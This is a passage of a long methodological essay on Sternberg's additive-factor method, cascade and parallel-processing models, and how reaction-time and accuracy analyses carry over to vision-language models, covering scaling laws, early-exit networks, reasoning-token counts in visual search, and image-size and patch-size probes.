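In 1979 the psychologist James McClelland proposed a model in which each process passes on activation as soon as it has any, without waiting for another process to finish. *Reading Aloud* compares this to water running down a flight of stairs. Coltheart points out in *Methods for modular modelling* that such cascaded models are by definition not stage models. Yet they can produce very nearly additive effects.

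The simplest version shows why. Each process moves towards the level of its input at some rate k, and the person responds when the last process reaches a threshold. If the threshold is high, the slowest process, with rate k_s, dominates the final approach, and the response time is approximately

t ≈ c + (1/k_s) × Σ log(k_j / (k_j − k_s)),

where the sum runs over all the other processes and c depends only on the threshold and the slowest rate. Each of the other processes contributes its own term. If the slowest rate is 5 per second, slowing one of the others from 20 to 12.5 per second adds about 45 milliseconds, whatever the rates of the rest. Factors that affect two different fast processes therefore add, although all the processes overlap in time. A factor that affects the slowest process interacts with the others, because k_s appears in every term.

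More detailed data can sometimes distinguish these models. In 1993 Roberts and Sternberg used the full distributions of reaction times as well as the averages. One of their tests assumes that stage durations are independent. Adding a random time from the easiest condition to a random time from the hardest should then give the same distribution as adding random times from the two mixed conditions, because both sums contain each version of each stage once. Across five data sets, the results were consistent with the stage model with independent durations but not with its competitors, including the cascade model. This is good evidence about those tasks, but it relies on thousands of timed responses and on the extra assumption of independence.

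Work with neural-network models raised a new objection to inferring stages from additive effects. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears. They are slower if the word names a different colour, such as "red" in green ink, and also if the ink is pale. Stafford, Ingram and Gurney found that these two effects were additive in an experiment with 20 people. In *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages* (2011), Stafford and Gurney reported that they could reproduce this result with a version of an existing network model of the task that they describe as single-stage. Stafford added in *It isn’t simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), on the blog idiolect, that both the staged and the single-stage versions could give either additive or interacting effects without any change to their architecture. He called it a logical fallacy to conclude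 that additive effects come from stages because stages may produce additive effects.

Sternberg replied in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013) that he had never claimed additivity proves stages. It supports them in the way that a correct prediction supports a theory without proving it. He also argued that every alternative known to produce additive effects, including the cascade model, does so because it contains distinct processes that the factors influence selectively. These alternatives therefore weaken the case for discrete stages without weakening the case for separately modifiable processes.

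Sternberg rejected the single-stage network as an exception because its effects were not additive. At five increasing colour strengths, a conflicting word slowed the network's responses, relative to a neutral word, by 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 arbitrary units. Additivity requires these numbers to be equal. The simulation also assumed that pale ink delays recognition of the word as much as recognition of the colour. Sternberg thought this implausible, since people probably recognise words mainly by their brightness contrast, which the experiment held constant. In a further experiment, the word appeared in white beside a coloured patch, so the strength of the colour could not affect the word's legibility, and the results were similar.

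Sternberg has the stronger argument about the Stroop data, since the network is a poor counterexample if the size of its conflict effect varies by 77%. But Stafford and Gurney's broader warning still holds, because a mechanism without discrete stages can come close enough to additivity to pass an imprecise test. Besner, Wartak and Robidoux (2008) mention simulations with a Hopfield network, a type of network that settles gradually into a stored pattern, which could not reproduce the additive effects of a word's legibility and its frequency. This failure does not rule out a whole class of models, but it shows that networks do not produce additivity automatically.

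Precise additive effects are evidence that a system contains at least two processes that can change separately. They are weaker evidence that one process finishes before the other begins, and no evidence about where either takes place. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, makes this last point by describing stages as actions rather than actors. A language model runs the same layers for every token it writes, so those layers could carry out two successive stages.

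Even the modest inference needs more care with artificial networks. Sternberg could reject the assumption about pale ink because psychologists know a lot about how people recognise words. An experimenter can't assume that a vision-language model recognises words independently of their colour, and would have to test this separately, for example by asking the model to read words in pale and strong colours.

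### Processes that run in parallel

Interactions don't prove that two factors affect the same stage either. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, showed this with a technique that engineers use to schedule projects. Suppose that two processes start together, that one takes 100 milliseconds and the other 150, and that the response has to wait for both. The shorter process has 50 milliseconds of slack, the time by which it can overrun without delaying the response. Lengthening it by 80 milliseconds delays the response by only 30, to 180. Lengthening the other process by 60 delays the response to 210. If both changes occur together, the response still comes at 210, because the longer process now takes 210 milliseconds and the shorter one only 180. The contrast is

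210 − 180 − 210 + 150 = −30,

although each change affected a different process.

Systems factorial technology, which James Townsend and Georges Nozawa introduced in 1995, uses such interactions to find out whether two processes run in series or in parallel, and whether the response needs both or only one. In a parallel system where either process is enough for a response, the contrast is positive. Slowing one process delays the response only a little if the other is still fast, but slowing both delays it much more.

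The average alone cannot separate all the possibilities, so the method also compares whole distributions. Let S(t) be the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded at time t. The survivor interaction contrast is

SIC(t) = S(slow, slow) − S(slow, fast) − S(fast, slow) + S(fast, fast),

with every term taken at time t. The total area under this curve equals the interaction contrast of the averages. Zhang and colleagues list the patterns for five arrangements:

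| Arrangement | Contrast of averages | SIC(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Series, both needed | zero | negative, then positive, with equal areas |
| Series, one is enough | zero | zero throughout |
| Parallel, both needed | negative | negative |
| Parallel, one is enough | positive | positive |
| Parallel, pooled into one decision (coactive) | positive | negative, then positive, with a smaller negative area |

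These patterns hold only if the influences are selective, if each manipulation really slows its process, and if people keep to one arrangement from trial to trial. Researchers usually check selective influence indirectly, by confirming that each manipulation raises the probability, at every point in time, that a person has not yet responded. Zhang and colleagues showed that this check can mislead. Their participants used a trackball to match the position of a dot or the shape of a figure. Each task required people to match two parameters, which ruled out any arrangement in which matching one was enough. The method gave a permissible arrangement when the data passed both the usual check and a direct test of selective influence, but with the usual check alone it sometimes gave an impossible one.

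Applying any of this to an AI model requires a substitute for reaction time, such as the number of reasoning tokens.

### Why accuracy needs a different scale

Accuracy is available for almost any model, but it combines across stages in a different way. Suppose that an answer is correct only if two stages both succeed, and that they fail independently with rates e₁ and e₂. The total error is

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) = e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂.

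With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, this gives 0.145, close to the sum of 0.15. With rates of 0.40 and 0.30, it gives 0.58, well below the sum of 0.70, because the two stages often fail on the same question and that counts as only one error.

Suppose now that one manipulation raises e₁ from 0.10 to 0.40 and another raises e₂ from 0.05 to 0.30. The influences are perfectly selective, but whether the effects add depends on the scale:

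| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.145 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.58 | −0.075 |
| Logarithm of accuracy | −0.16 | −0.56 | −0.46 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Log-odds of an error | −1.77 | −0.28 | −0.53 | 0.32 | −0.64 |

The logarithm of accuracy is the right scale here because it turns a product into a sum. Sternberg reports that in 1985 Schweickert found this multiplicative pattern in several sets of human accuracy data and explained it by the same rule, that each stage has to work for the response to be correct. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that fails at a stage may still guess correctly a quarter of the time, so the experimenter should subtract the effect of guessing before taking logarithms.

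Choosing the scale after seeing the data would make the test worthless. If both manipulations always make performance worse, stretching the scale in some way will make any two-by-two table additive. The scale therefore has to follow from a hypothesis about how the stages combine. Using more than two levels of each factor also helps, because a single scale must then make many interaction contrasts zero at once.

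Effects that add on the wrong scale can point to a single shared stage instead of two separate ones. Sternberg discusses a model of how people detect faint striped patterns in which a single channel responds to two patterns, and the second acts like extra contrast in the first. If the chance of detection follows a logistic curve, the effects of the two patterns add on the log-odds scale because the same channel processes both. Similarly, a language model's layers all add their outputs to one running total, so two pieces of evidence may have additive effects on the logits only because that total contains both. Additive effects on log-probabilities are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of two stages.

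### An additive law for vision-language models

A large study of VLMs found a pattern that looks much like an additive-factor result. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models from two families, InternVL and QwenVL, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. They resized the images to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer edge and counted the visual tokens, the vectors through which the image enters the language model. This gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size, which they describe with the formula

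error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β.

Here N is the number of parameters in the language model, R is the number of visual tokens, and e∞, A, B, α and β are constants. e∞ is the error that would remain if both N and R grew without limit. Zhao and colleagues fitted all five constants separately for each of 20 pairs of model series and benchmark. Together, the fits explain about 90% of the variation in error (R² = 0.898).

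N and R appear in separate terms, so the benefit of more visual tokens is the same for a small language model as for a large one. For the Qwen3-VL series on the V\* benchmark, the formula gives an error of 0.288 with 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 visual tokens. Quadrupling the visual tokens reduces the error by 0.083, quadrupling the parameters reduces it by 0.032, and doing both reduces it by 0.115. The interaction contrast is exactly zero, as it was for blurred digits and longer lists. Because the formula's separate terms guarantee this result, it doesn't show that there is one stage for seeing, helped by visual tokens, and another for reasoning, helped by parameters.

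Zhao and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They adapted their law from the Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how a language model's loss depends on its size and the amount of its training data. They kept the form of that law but replaced the amount of training data with the number of visual tokens. They use the result to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger language model and a more detailed image. Neither the derivation nor this use depends on what happens inside a model.

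They did compare their law with alternatives, using the same exponents for all 20 groups. A multiplicative form, e∞ + K/(N^α R^β), had a squared error 53.2% higher than the separable law. A coupled form, which adds a term C/(NR)^γ to the separable law, reduced the squared error by 3.1% but needed 21 more parameters. It raised the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, by 115.2. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler law as a summary of the data.

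The comparison is much less informative about stages, because none of the candidate formulas describes two stages that fail independently. If such stages had error rates A/N^α and B/R^β, the total error would be the sum of the two rates minus their product. Zhao and colleagues did not allow C to be negative, so their coupled form cannot represent this. Their multiplicative form cannot represent it either, because it multiplies error rates rather than success rates.

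The data could hardly have distinguished the two-stage rule from the additive law in any case. In the Qwen3-VL example, the two-stage rule implies an interaction contrast of only −0.083 × 0.032, or about −0.003. An experiment would need roughly 800,000 independent questions in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the whole study had only 536,781 evaluations.

Other results in the study also leave room for interactions. Zhao and colleagues withheld one intermediate model size at a time and predicted its errors. With shared exponents, the coupled form's predictions were typically off by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the additive form. With separate exponents for each group, the two forms did equally well. A version of the law that is additive in the log-odds of an error predicted withheld intermediate sizes about as well as the original, with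 typical errors of 4.43 and 4.47 points. Effects that add exactly on one of these scales generally interact on the other, so the data do not establish on which scale, if any, they add.

The InternVL models provide a particularly weak test because their token counts usually varied too little to show whether the effect of token count depends on the size of the language model. These models cut each image into a number of tiles that depends mainly on its proportions, so resizing an image often leaves the token count unchanged. Within a typical group, the highest count was only 1.22 times the lowest. In the QwenVL models, the count varied by a factor of at least 34 over the image sizes common to all the benchmarks, but in three of their eight groups the fitted benefit of a larger language model had practically vanished by 7 billion parameters.

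A more basic problem, even with perfect data, is that changing N means replacing one model with another. Sternberg's method requires a factor that alters a stage within a process that otherwise stays the same. Zhao and colleagues note that larger models in a series may also differ in their image encoder, training data and training recipe, so changing the model can affect every stage at once or replace one set of stages with another. Image size comes closer to meeting the requirement because the model stays the same, although more visual tokens also give the language model more to process.

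A proper test would use one model and vary two features of its input, such as the size of the image and the number of reasoning steps in the question. The experimenter would choose the measurement scale in advance and make both manipulations strong, because the additive and two-stage rules differ clearly only when both stages fail often. With the error rates in the table above, about 1,200 independent questions per condition would give an 80% chance of telling the rules apart.

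## Substitutes for reaction time: early exits and reasoning tokens

Sternberg's method requires reaction times that vary with difficulty, but a standard neural network performs the same operations for a clear photograph as for a murky one. A language model's forward pass takes longer for a longer input, but not for a harder question of the same length.

Researchers have tried two ways to replace reaction time. One is to study networks that can stop before their last layer or repeat their calculation until they have enough evidence. The other is to count the reasoning tokens a language model writes before it answers.

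### Networks that can stop early

In an early-exit network, some of the middle layers have their own classifiers. After each classifier runs, the program checks whether confidence in the top answer has reached a chosen threshold. If so, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers, so easy images take less time.

In *Response Time Analysis for Explainability of Visual Processing in CNNs* (2020), Taylor, Shekhar and Taylor ran reaction-time experiments on MSDNet, an image classifier of this kind with 38 layers and exits after layers 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38. Averaged over all confidence thresholds, its response time was 27.40 milliseconds for photographs from ImageNet, on which it had been trained, and 39.77 milliseconds for photographs from ObjectNet, which show everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the ObjectNet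 pictures require more complex features, which only the later layers provide. But a network may also be less confident about unfamiliar pictures at every exit, and this alone would delay its answer.

Their second experiment, which had better controls, used 62 indoor scenes, each photographed in four versions. In one scene, the object was either a pot or a clock, and it either sat in a pile of dishes or was stuck to the dishwasher door. MSDNet took longer when the object did not belong in the scene (p = 0.031), but an impossible position made no reliable difference. The delay disappeared when the photographs lacked the object, so the backgrounds probably did not cause it. It also disappeared in a version of MSDNet with better early classifiers, which suggests that it was a peculiarity of one trained network.

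If a network gives a confident answer at layer 17, 17 layers are enough for that answer. An exit therefore sets an upper limit on the depth of processing required, which human reaction times cannot do, but it doesn't show where one stage ends and another begins. Taylor and colleagues could not even tell at what depth the mismatched objects had their effect, because the effect did not differ reliably between exits.

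In principle, the exit is visible from outside, since the researchers timed it with an ordinary system clock. However, they ran the network on their own machine, one image at a time, and also recorded the confidence of all five classifiers. On a remote service, network traffic and queues add delays. If these delays vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, an 80% chance of detecting a 12-millisecond difference requires about 1,000 requests for each kind of image. If the service processes images in batches and returns all the answers together, the difference may not be visible.

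### Networks that repeat their calculation

*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) presents RTNet, a model of human decisions that gets its variable response times in another way. RTNet processes the same image repeatedly, each time with slightly different, randomly drawn weights. After each pass, it adds the evidence for each possible answer to that answer's running total, and it responds when one total reaches a threshold. If an average pass adds 0.5 units for the correct answer and the threshold is 4, the network needs about eight passes. If noise in the image halves the evidence per pass, it needs about 16.

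Rafiei and colleagues compared 60 trained copies of RTNet with 60 people who identified handwritten digits in noise. More noise slowed all 60 people and 58 of the 60 RTNet copies. It slowed only 36 of 60 copies of an early-exit network based on MSDNet, so exit times are not a very reliable measure of difficulty.

A long response time also means different things in the two designs. In MSDNet, the image went through more layers, whereas in RTNet it went through the same layers more times, so a harder image adds no new stage. Reasoning tokens resemble RTNet in this respect, because a language model runs all its layers again for every token.

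### Visual search

Much of the work on reasoning tokens as a measure of time uses visual search, in which a person looks for a target among distractors and reports whether it is there. The number of items on the display is the set size, and the increase in reaction time per additional item is the search slope. If a single feature distinguishes the target, as with a red T among black Ts, the slope is close to zero and the target seems to pop out. In a conjunction search, such as looking for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, only a combination of features identifies the target, and reaction time rises with set size.

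The classic explanation is that people detect single features everywhere at once but have to inspect combinations item by item. *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* (Li, Kadohisa and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the simplest serial search predicts. If each item takes time Δt to check, establishing that the target is absent takes NΔt, because all N items must be checked. If the target is present, the search can stop on finding it, on average after (N + 1)/2 items. The slope of search time against N is therefore Δt when the target is absent and Δt/2 when it is present.

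Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave such displays to VLMs and counted tokens instead of milliseconds. Each display contained 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and half included the target. Wick used 25 displays for each combination of search type, set size and target presence, 400 in all, and compared the results with about 76,000 human trials from an existing study.

Every model found the single-feature targets without error, and no model's token count rose by more than 0.5 per additional item. In the conjunction search, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 4.98 more tokens for each additional item when the target was present (95% confidence interval 3.91 to 6.06). Going from 4 letters to 32 added about 140 tokens, and as many forward passes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode on, had a slope of 2.76 tokens per item. Both remained 98% accurate with 32 letters,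 whereas GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning tokens, fell to chance (50%).

So far the token counts look much like human reaction times. The trials without a target look different:

| Search | Slope, target present | Slope, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction | 9.2 ms per item | 25.7 ms per item |
| GPT-5.5, conjunction | 4.98 tokens per item | 2.94 tokens per item |
| Claude Opus 4.8, conjunction | 0.90 tokens per item | 0.07 tokens per item |
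| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens per item | 12.5 tokens per item |

In the conjunction search, both models reversed the human order. Wick infers that they do not go through the display item by item before answering "no", but also suggests that a model may find the target first and then write a justification, which a "no" doesn't require. When all the letters were black (last row), GPT-5.5's slope was more than three times as steep without a target as with one, much as in people. Its reversal therefore depends on the display, which makes it even harder to draw a general conclusion about absent targets.

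### Blurring the letters

A display with more letters might require more work simply because small shapes are hard to make out. Wick tested this by shrinking each image and enlarging it back to its original size, which blurs the strokes that distinguish a T from an L. The layout and colours stayed the same, and the model received the same number of pixels in every version.

With 32 letters, GPT-5.5 used at least as many reasoning tokens on sharp letters as on mildly blurred ones. The count was lowest at an intermediate level of blur and rose again only when the letters were reduced to smears a few pixels wide. If the model had been using its tokens to make out the letters, even mild blur should have raised the count. In the feature search, the count stayed flat at every level of blur, as one would expect if colour alone was enough.

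This is good evidence that sharpness did not limit GPT-5.5 on the original displays, but weaker evidence that the tokens measure search. Accuracy did not fall at any level of blur, so there is no independent evidence that mild blur made the letters harder to recognise. The control also doesn't rule out that the model writes longer descriptions of more varied displays. The feature displays were just as crowded as the conjunction displays, so the number of letters can't be the whole explanation, but they contained only one kind of letter instead of two.

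### A correct answer on four tokens

Wick ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a mode that lets the model set how much reasoning it writes. In the search for a black T among black Ls, it wrote three or four tokens per trial at every set size and made no mistakes. GPT-5.5 went from about 80 tokens with four letters to 422 with 32 on the displays without a T, and was slightly less accurate.

The token counts don't establish that GPT-5.5 searched serially and Claude in parallel, which is how the slopes would usually be read. Claude's result shows only that its image processing and a handful of forward passes were enough for up to 32 letters. The token count can't measure what happened within those passes, and language models can solve some multi-step problems without visible reasoning. GPT-5.5 might have been able to answer with as few tokens as Claude, in which case its 422 tokens reflect a habit acquired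 in training.

Token counts need to be read together with errors, because the same difficulty can appear as extra tokens in one model and as errors in another. In a further experiment, Wick asked both models whether a display of upright bars contained a tilted one. When it did not, GPT-5.5 was always right but wrote a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out an upright bar among tilted ones. Claude again wrote very little, and was right on only 51 of 100 displays, compared with 96 of 100 for the reverse question. People find this case easy, since a tilted bar among upright ones pops out. The two questions used different words, "tilted" and "vertical", so the difficulty might come partly from the wording.

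### Search without reasoning tokens

Experimenters can avoid the problem of deliberation by measuring accuracy in models that answer directly. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B could identify which quarter of an image contained the target. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The study also tested 90 people, who saw each image only briefly so that they would make errors too.

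In one experiment, the target was a circle slightly larger than the distractors, which numbered up to 49. When the target's radius was 30 pixels, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time regardless of the number of distractors. At 25 pixels its accuracy was 72% and fell slightly as distractors were added, and at 22.5 pixels it was 43% and fell more steeply. People showed a similar pattern. Claude's accuracy fell with more distractors at all three target sizes, and Llama performed poorly throughout.

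Only the size difference changed across the three conditions, while the feature and the question stayed the same. GPT-4o's performance shifted gradually from pop-out to a clear set-size effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such an effect always marks a separate stage for combining features. Weaker evidence about each circle is enough to explain the shift.

A network that examines all items in parallel can show either accuracy that falls as distractors are added or accuracy that stays flat. Suppose it examines each item independently and has a 1% chance of mistaking any one distractor for the target. With four distractors, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With 32, it is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. If the distractors are so different from the target that the network almost never makes this mistake, accuracy stays flat.

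Põder (2017), in *Capacity limitations of visual search in deep convolutional neural network*, tested AlexNet, an old image classifier that passes each image through its layers once and has no mechanism for attending to one place after another. Its performance still got worse as the number of items, N, rose from one to eight. Põder fitted a model in which the variance of the noise on each item grows as N^c, where c = 0 means unlimited capacity and c = 1 means a fixed capacity shared among the items. The fitted c for AlexNet was between 0.54 and 0.64, both for simple features such as colour and for rotated Ts, whose parts have to be combined. A network can therefore show a set-size effect without inspecting items one at a time or having special difficulty with combinations.

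Accuracy can still provide evidence about the order of operations if the displays are well chosen. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, tested 1,250 people and three Google models without reasoning on the same images, which had up to 256 items. The target was a yellow square. One 128-item condition had 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares as distractors, and another had 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. A search that first discards everything blue and then checks shapes has 64 distractors left in the first condition and 42 in the second. People did find the second condition easier, but the models made more errors on it.

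This counts against a clean colour filter followed by a shape check in those models. It also counts against a filter for squares followed by a colour check, which makes the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the single forward pass, which does not let a model filter the display and then look again. That goes a little too far, because a pass has many layers, and a later layer could in principle work on what an earlier one had filtered.

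The models' errors were also lopsided. In the harder condition, they tended to answer "present" whether or not the target was there. In a three-dimensional search that also involved surface texture, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that was absent. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore come from a shift towards one answer rather than a change in the models' ability to detect the target. Experimenters should report error rates separately for displays with and without a target, because an average of 50% could result from random guessing or from giving the same answer every time.

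### Serial and parallel searches with the same slope

Even a perfect measure of time would not settle whether a search is serial. Suppose a serial search checks one item at a time, and each check takes an exponentially distributed time with an average of 50 milliseconds. Checking four items then takes 200 milliseconds on average. Now suppose all four checks start together but share a fixed capacity, so each runs at a quarter of the speed. Any one of them would take 200 milliseconds on average at that speed, but the first of the four to finish does so after an average of 50. The other three then share the freed capacity, so the next finishes 50 milliseconds later on average, and so on until the fourth finishes at an average of 200, the same as in the serial search.

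If the target is present and equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, both searches find it after an average of 125 milliseconds, and the full distributions of their times are also the same. For an experimenter who has only these times, D* is zero, and no number of trials can distinguish the two searches.

Times can rise with the number of checks even if capacity is unlimited. If every check takes 50 milliseconds on average however many run at once, the slowest of four takes 104 milliseconds on average and the slowest of 32 takes 203. This increase is far smaller than in a serial search, and it follows a curve rather than a straight line.

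Townsend (2016), in *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search*, therefore treats slopes mainly as a measure of how well a system handles a greater workload. He considers them poor evidence about whether the system works serially or in parallel, except that a flat slope rules out any reasonable serial search, because checking more items one by one takes longer.

This exception applies to artificial networks only with qualification. *Psychlab* (2018) describes visual-search experiments with an agent that acts in a simulated world and so has reaction times. Human reaction times rose with set size in the conjunction search, but the agent's stayed flat, as its developers expected of a convolutional network that does the same amount of computation on every image. We can infer very little from a flat slope if the design guarantees it. We can also infer very little from Claude's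 three or four tokens. The image encoder processes all the patches at once, and its layers still run one after another, but neither fact affects the token count.

When a model writes out its reasoning, some of its processing is necessarily serial, because each token depends on the ones before it. But a rising token count does not show that the model checks one letter per step. The count could also rise because the model goes over the whole display several times or writes more about its conclusion.

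### What determines the number of tokens

Outside visual search, the best-known evidence for token counts comes from Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT, who gave seven kinds of problems to people and to reasoning models. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem requires. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report how closely token counts for one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, correlated with human response times. The correlation was 0.97 across the seven kinds of problems, but averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind, or about a third of the variation. The correlation within each kind is more relevant to stages, since the one across kinds could arise merely because puzzles take both people and models longer than sums do.

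Hu and Wang also found that token counts respond to fairly fine differences in arithmetic. More digits, more numbers to add or a carry increased the count in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is hard to explain if a model writes a standard amount of text. But they think the model learns in training how many tokens to use for which problems, rather than working this out each time. Their evidence is that the correlations with human times hardly changed between low, medium and high reasoning effort. This is a weak test, because the setting had almost no effect on the number of tokens for arithmetic. Stronger evidence comes from earlier work they describe, in which smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote at length, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

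In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) compared token counts with the true amount of work a problem requires. They trained a small transformer on 500,000 mazes, together with the written steps of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. On new mazes of the same type, the length of the model's text roughly matched the number of steps A\* would need. On some other types, the two were unrelated. In open grids with no walls, where finding a path is trivial, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length depends on how similar a problem is to the training data. However, since the model failed on nearly all the open grids, these results are better evidence of how its reasoning breaks down than of how long successful reasoning takes.

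Other results also suggest that token counts should not be read as reaction times. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked people and models to choose the better explanation of a short story. After controlling for the length of the text, Arthur found correlations between token counts and human times of 0.23 to 0.55 in seven reasoning models. The correlation was still 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model and wrote out its steps only because it was prompted to. In tasks with invented words, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reports that models write more when they get a problem wrong than when they get the same problem right, the opposite of what people do. Because a long text can be a sign of failure, experimenters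 should analyse correct and incorrect trials separately.

### What a search slope can still establish

If a model reliably writes more tokens for one kind of display than for another, something in the displays affects how much it writes. In Wick's study, GPT-5.5 must have picked up some difference between feature and conjunction displays, since its instructions were the same for both. This conclusion holds whether the search is serial or parallel and whatever policy the model learned in training, but it does not establish that there are two stages. An additive-factor experiment on token counts would have the same problem, because additive or interacting effects could come from the policy that governs the writing.

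Low token counts can support a stronger conclusion if accuracy is high. Claude's results on the black letters show that a model can do this search without writing out its steps, so the task does not require a written, item-by-item search. High counts don't show that the tokens were necessary, and the experimenter has to remove the tokens to find out. Wick's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 come close to such a test. With 32 letters in the conjunction search, its accuracy was 98% with reasoning and 90% without, a difference of four displays out of 50, so most of the search apparently did not depend on the reasoning tokens.

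## Changing the size of the stimulus

The size of an image is easy to vary, and accuracy at different sizes is evidence about how a network encodes the image. Suppose we show a vision-language model the same letters at many sizes. If limited resolution is the problem, accuracy should be near chance for tiny letters, rise steeply over a narrow range of sizes and then level off. If the model tolerates changes of scale, accuracy should be the same at every size. If the encoder samples the image on a fixed grid, accuracy should fall and recover at regular intervals as the letters grow, because their edges move in and out of alignment with the grid.

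In *VisualDeltas* (2026), the curve for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks like a resolution limit. Accuracy stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% until the images were reduced to 40% of their original resolution, then fell to 56.5% at 20% and 33.4% at 10%. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognise the font, size and colour of text. Qwen3-VL-8B's curve was flat, with about 50% accuracy from a quarter of the original image size to twice that size. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did best at the original size, and doubling it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A resolution limit alone doesn't explain why enlarging the images would reduce accuracy, and the paper attributes the peak to the image sizes in the models' training data. The curve also depends on the question. At a quarter of the original size, these two models identified font size no better than chance but still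 got more than 97% of colours right.

### Where small details disappear

A steep rise in accuracy as letters get larger shows that small letters are a problem, but not at which stage of processing the model loses them. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested whether the initial shrinking of the image is responsible. They printed random five-character codes at ten heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, on plain canvases between 1,024 and 8,000 pixels wide, and estimated the height at which each model read half the codes correctly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this height was 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas and 12.0 on the largest, which the service shrinks most.

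A second test compared two amounts of shrinking on the same models. Newer Claude models shrink these large canvases to a width of about 2,212 pixels, while the limit for older models reduces them to about 1,270. If shrinking alone determines what a model can read, the smallest readable size should be 1.74 times as large under the older limit (2,212/1,270). On the largest canvas, it was 1.73 times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 times for Sonnet. On the next largest, it was only about 1.55 times as large for both, so shrinking seems to explain much of the difficulty in reading small stimuli, but not all of it.

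Vohra and Xu also used readable sizes to estimate how far Gemini shrinks images, which Google does not publish. Gemini 3.8 Flash needed letters 13.2 pixels high on the largest canvas at its "high" setting, but only 4.2 pixels high on a small canvas that it presumably did not shrink. This suggests that the large canvas shrank by a factor of 13.2/4.2 = 3.1, from 8,000 pixels to about 2,500. The 2,500 figure may be too high, because 4.2 is close to the smallest height they tested. A growing readable size also does not prove that images are being shrunk, since the readable size for Qwen3.8-27B grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across canvases that its host does not shrink.

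A model can also fail to use a detail that survives the shrinking. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed a purple detail that was visible in the pixels it had received. The model answered correctly when the researchers enlarged those same pixels eightfold in each direction, which added no information but spread them over more patches. A size limit can therefore result from how coarsely the encoder divides the image.

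### Patch borders that show up as errors

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found a way to measure this division from outside. They drew a grid of six by six cells, gave each cell one of eight colours at random, and asked the model for the size of the grid. They varied the cell width, d, and collected answers to 1,200 images at each width. With too many colours, a model could simply count the different colours in a row, and with too few, the task was so hard that models guessed at every width.

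Suppose the encoder's patches are 16 pixels wide. If the cells are 32 pixels wide, their borders lie at 32, 64, 96 and so on, which are also patch borders, so every patch contains a single colour. If the cells are 36 pixels wide, the first border falls inside the third patch, which covers pixels 32 to 48 and therefore contains an edge. A model that relies on edges within patches should do worse when the cell width is a multiple of 16 than at the widths in between.

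Accuracy dropped at widths of 48, 64 and 80 pixels for Qwen3-VL 30B, and at 32, 48, 64 and 80 for GPT-4.1-mini, which implies that both models use 16-pixel patches. For Claude 3.7, it dropped at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84, which implies 14-pixel patches. People can see the grid equally well at all these widths.

Hu and colleagues used a permutation test to avoid judging the curves by eye. For each candidate period T, they compared accuracy at multiples of T with accuracy at all other widths. They then shuffled the accuracies among the widths many times and counted how often the shuffled data showed an equally large drop. For GPT-4.1-mini, a period of 16 gave p = 0.0001. The next best candidate was 8, with p = 0.01, which is unsurprising because every multiple of 16 is also a multiple of 8.

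### The period formula and its ambiguity

GPT-4o showed no regular drops at first. This makes sense if the service resizes every image to a fixed width S, because a grid of six cells that fills the image then always has cells S/6 pixels wide, whatever their original width. To get around this, Hu and colleagues placed the grid in the top left corner of a larger black canvas with a constant width L. Resizing multiplies everything on the canvas by S/L, so a cell of width d arrives with a width of dS/L. Its borders coincide with patch borders when

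dS/L = kP,

where P is the patch width and k is any whole number. The drops are therefore separated by a period of

T = PL/S.

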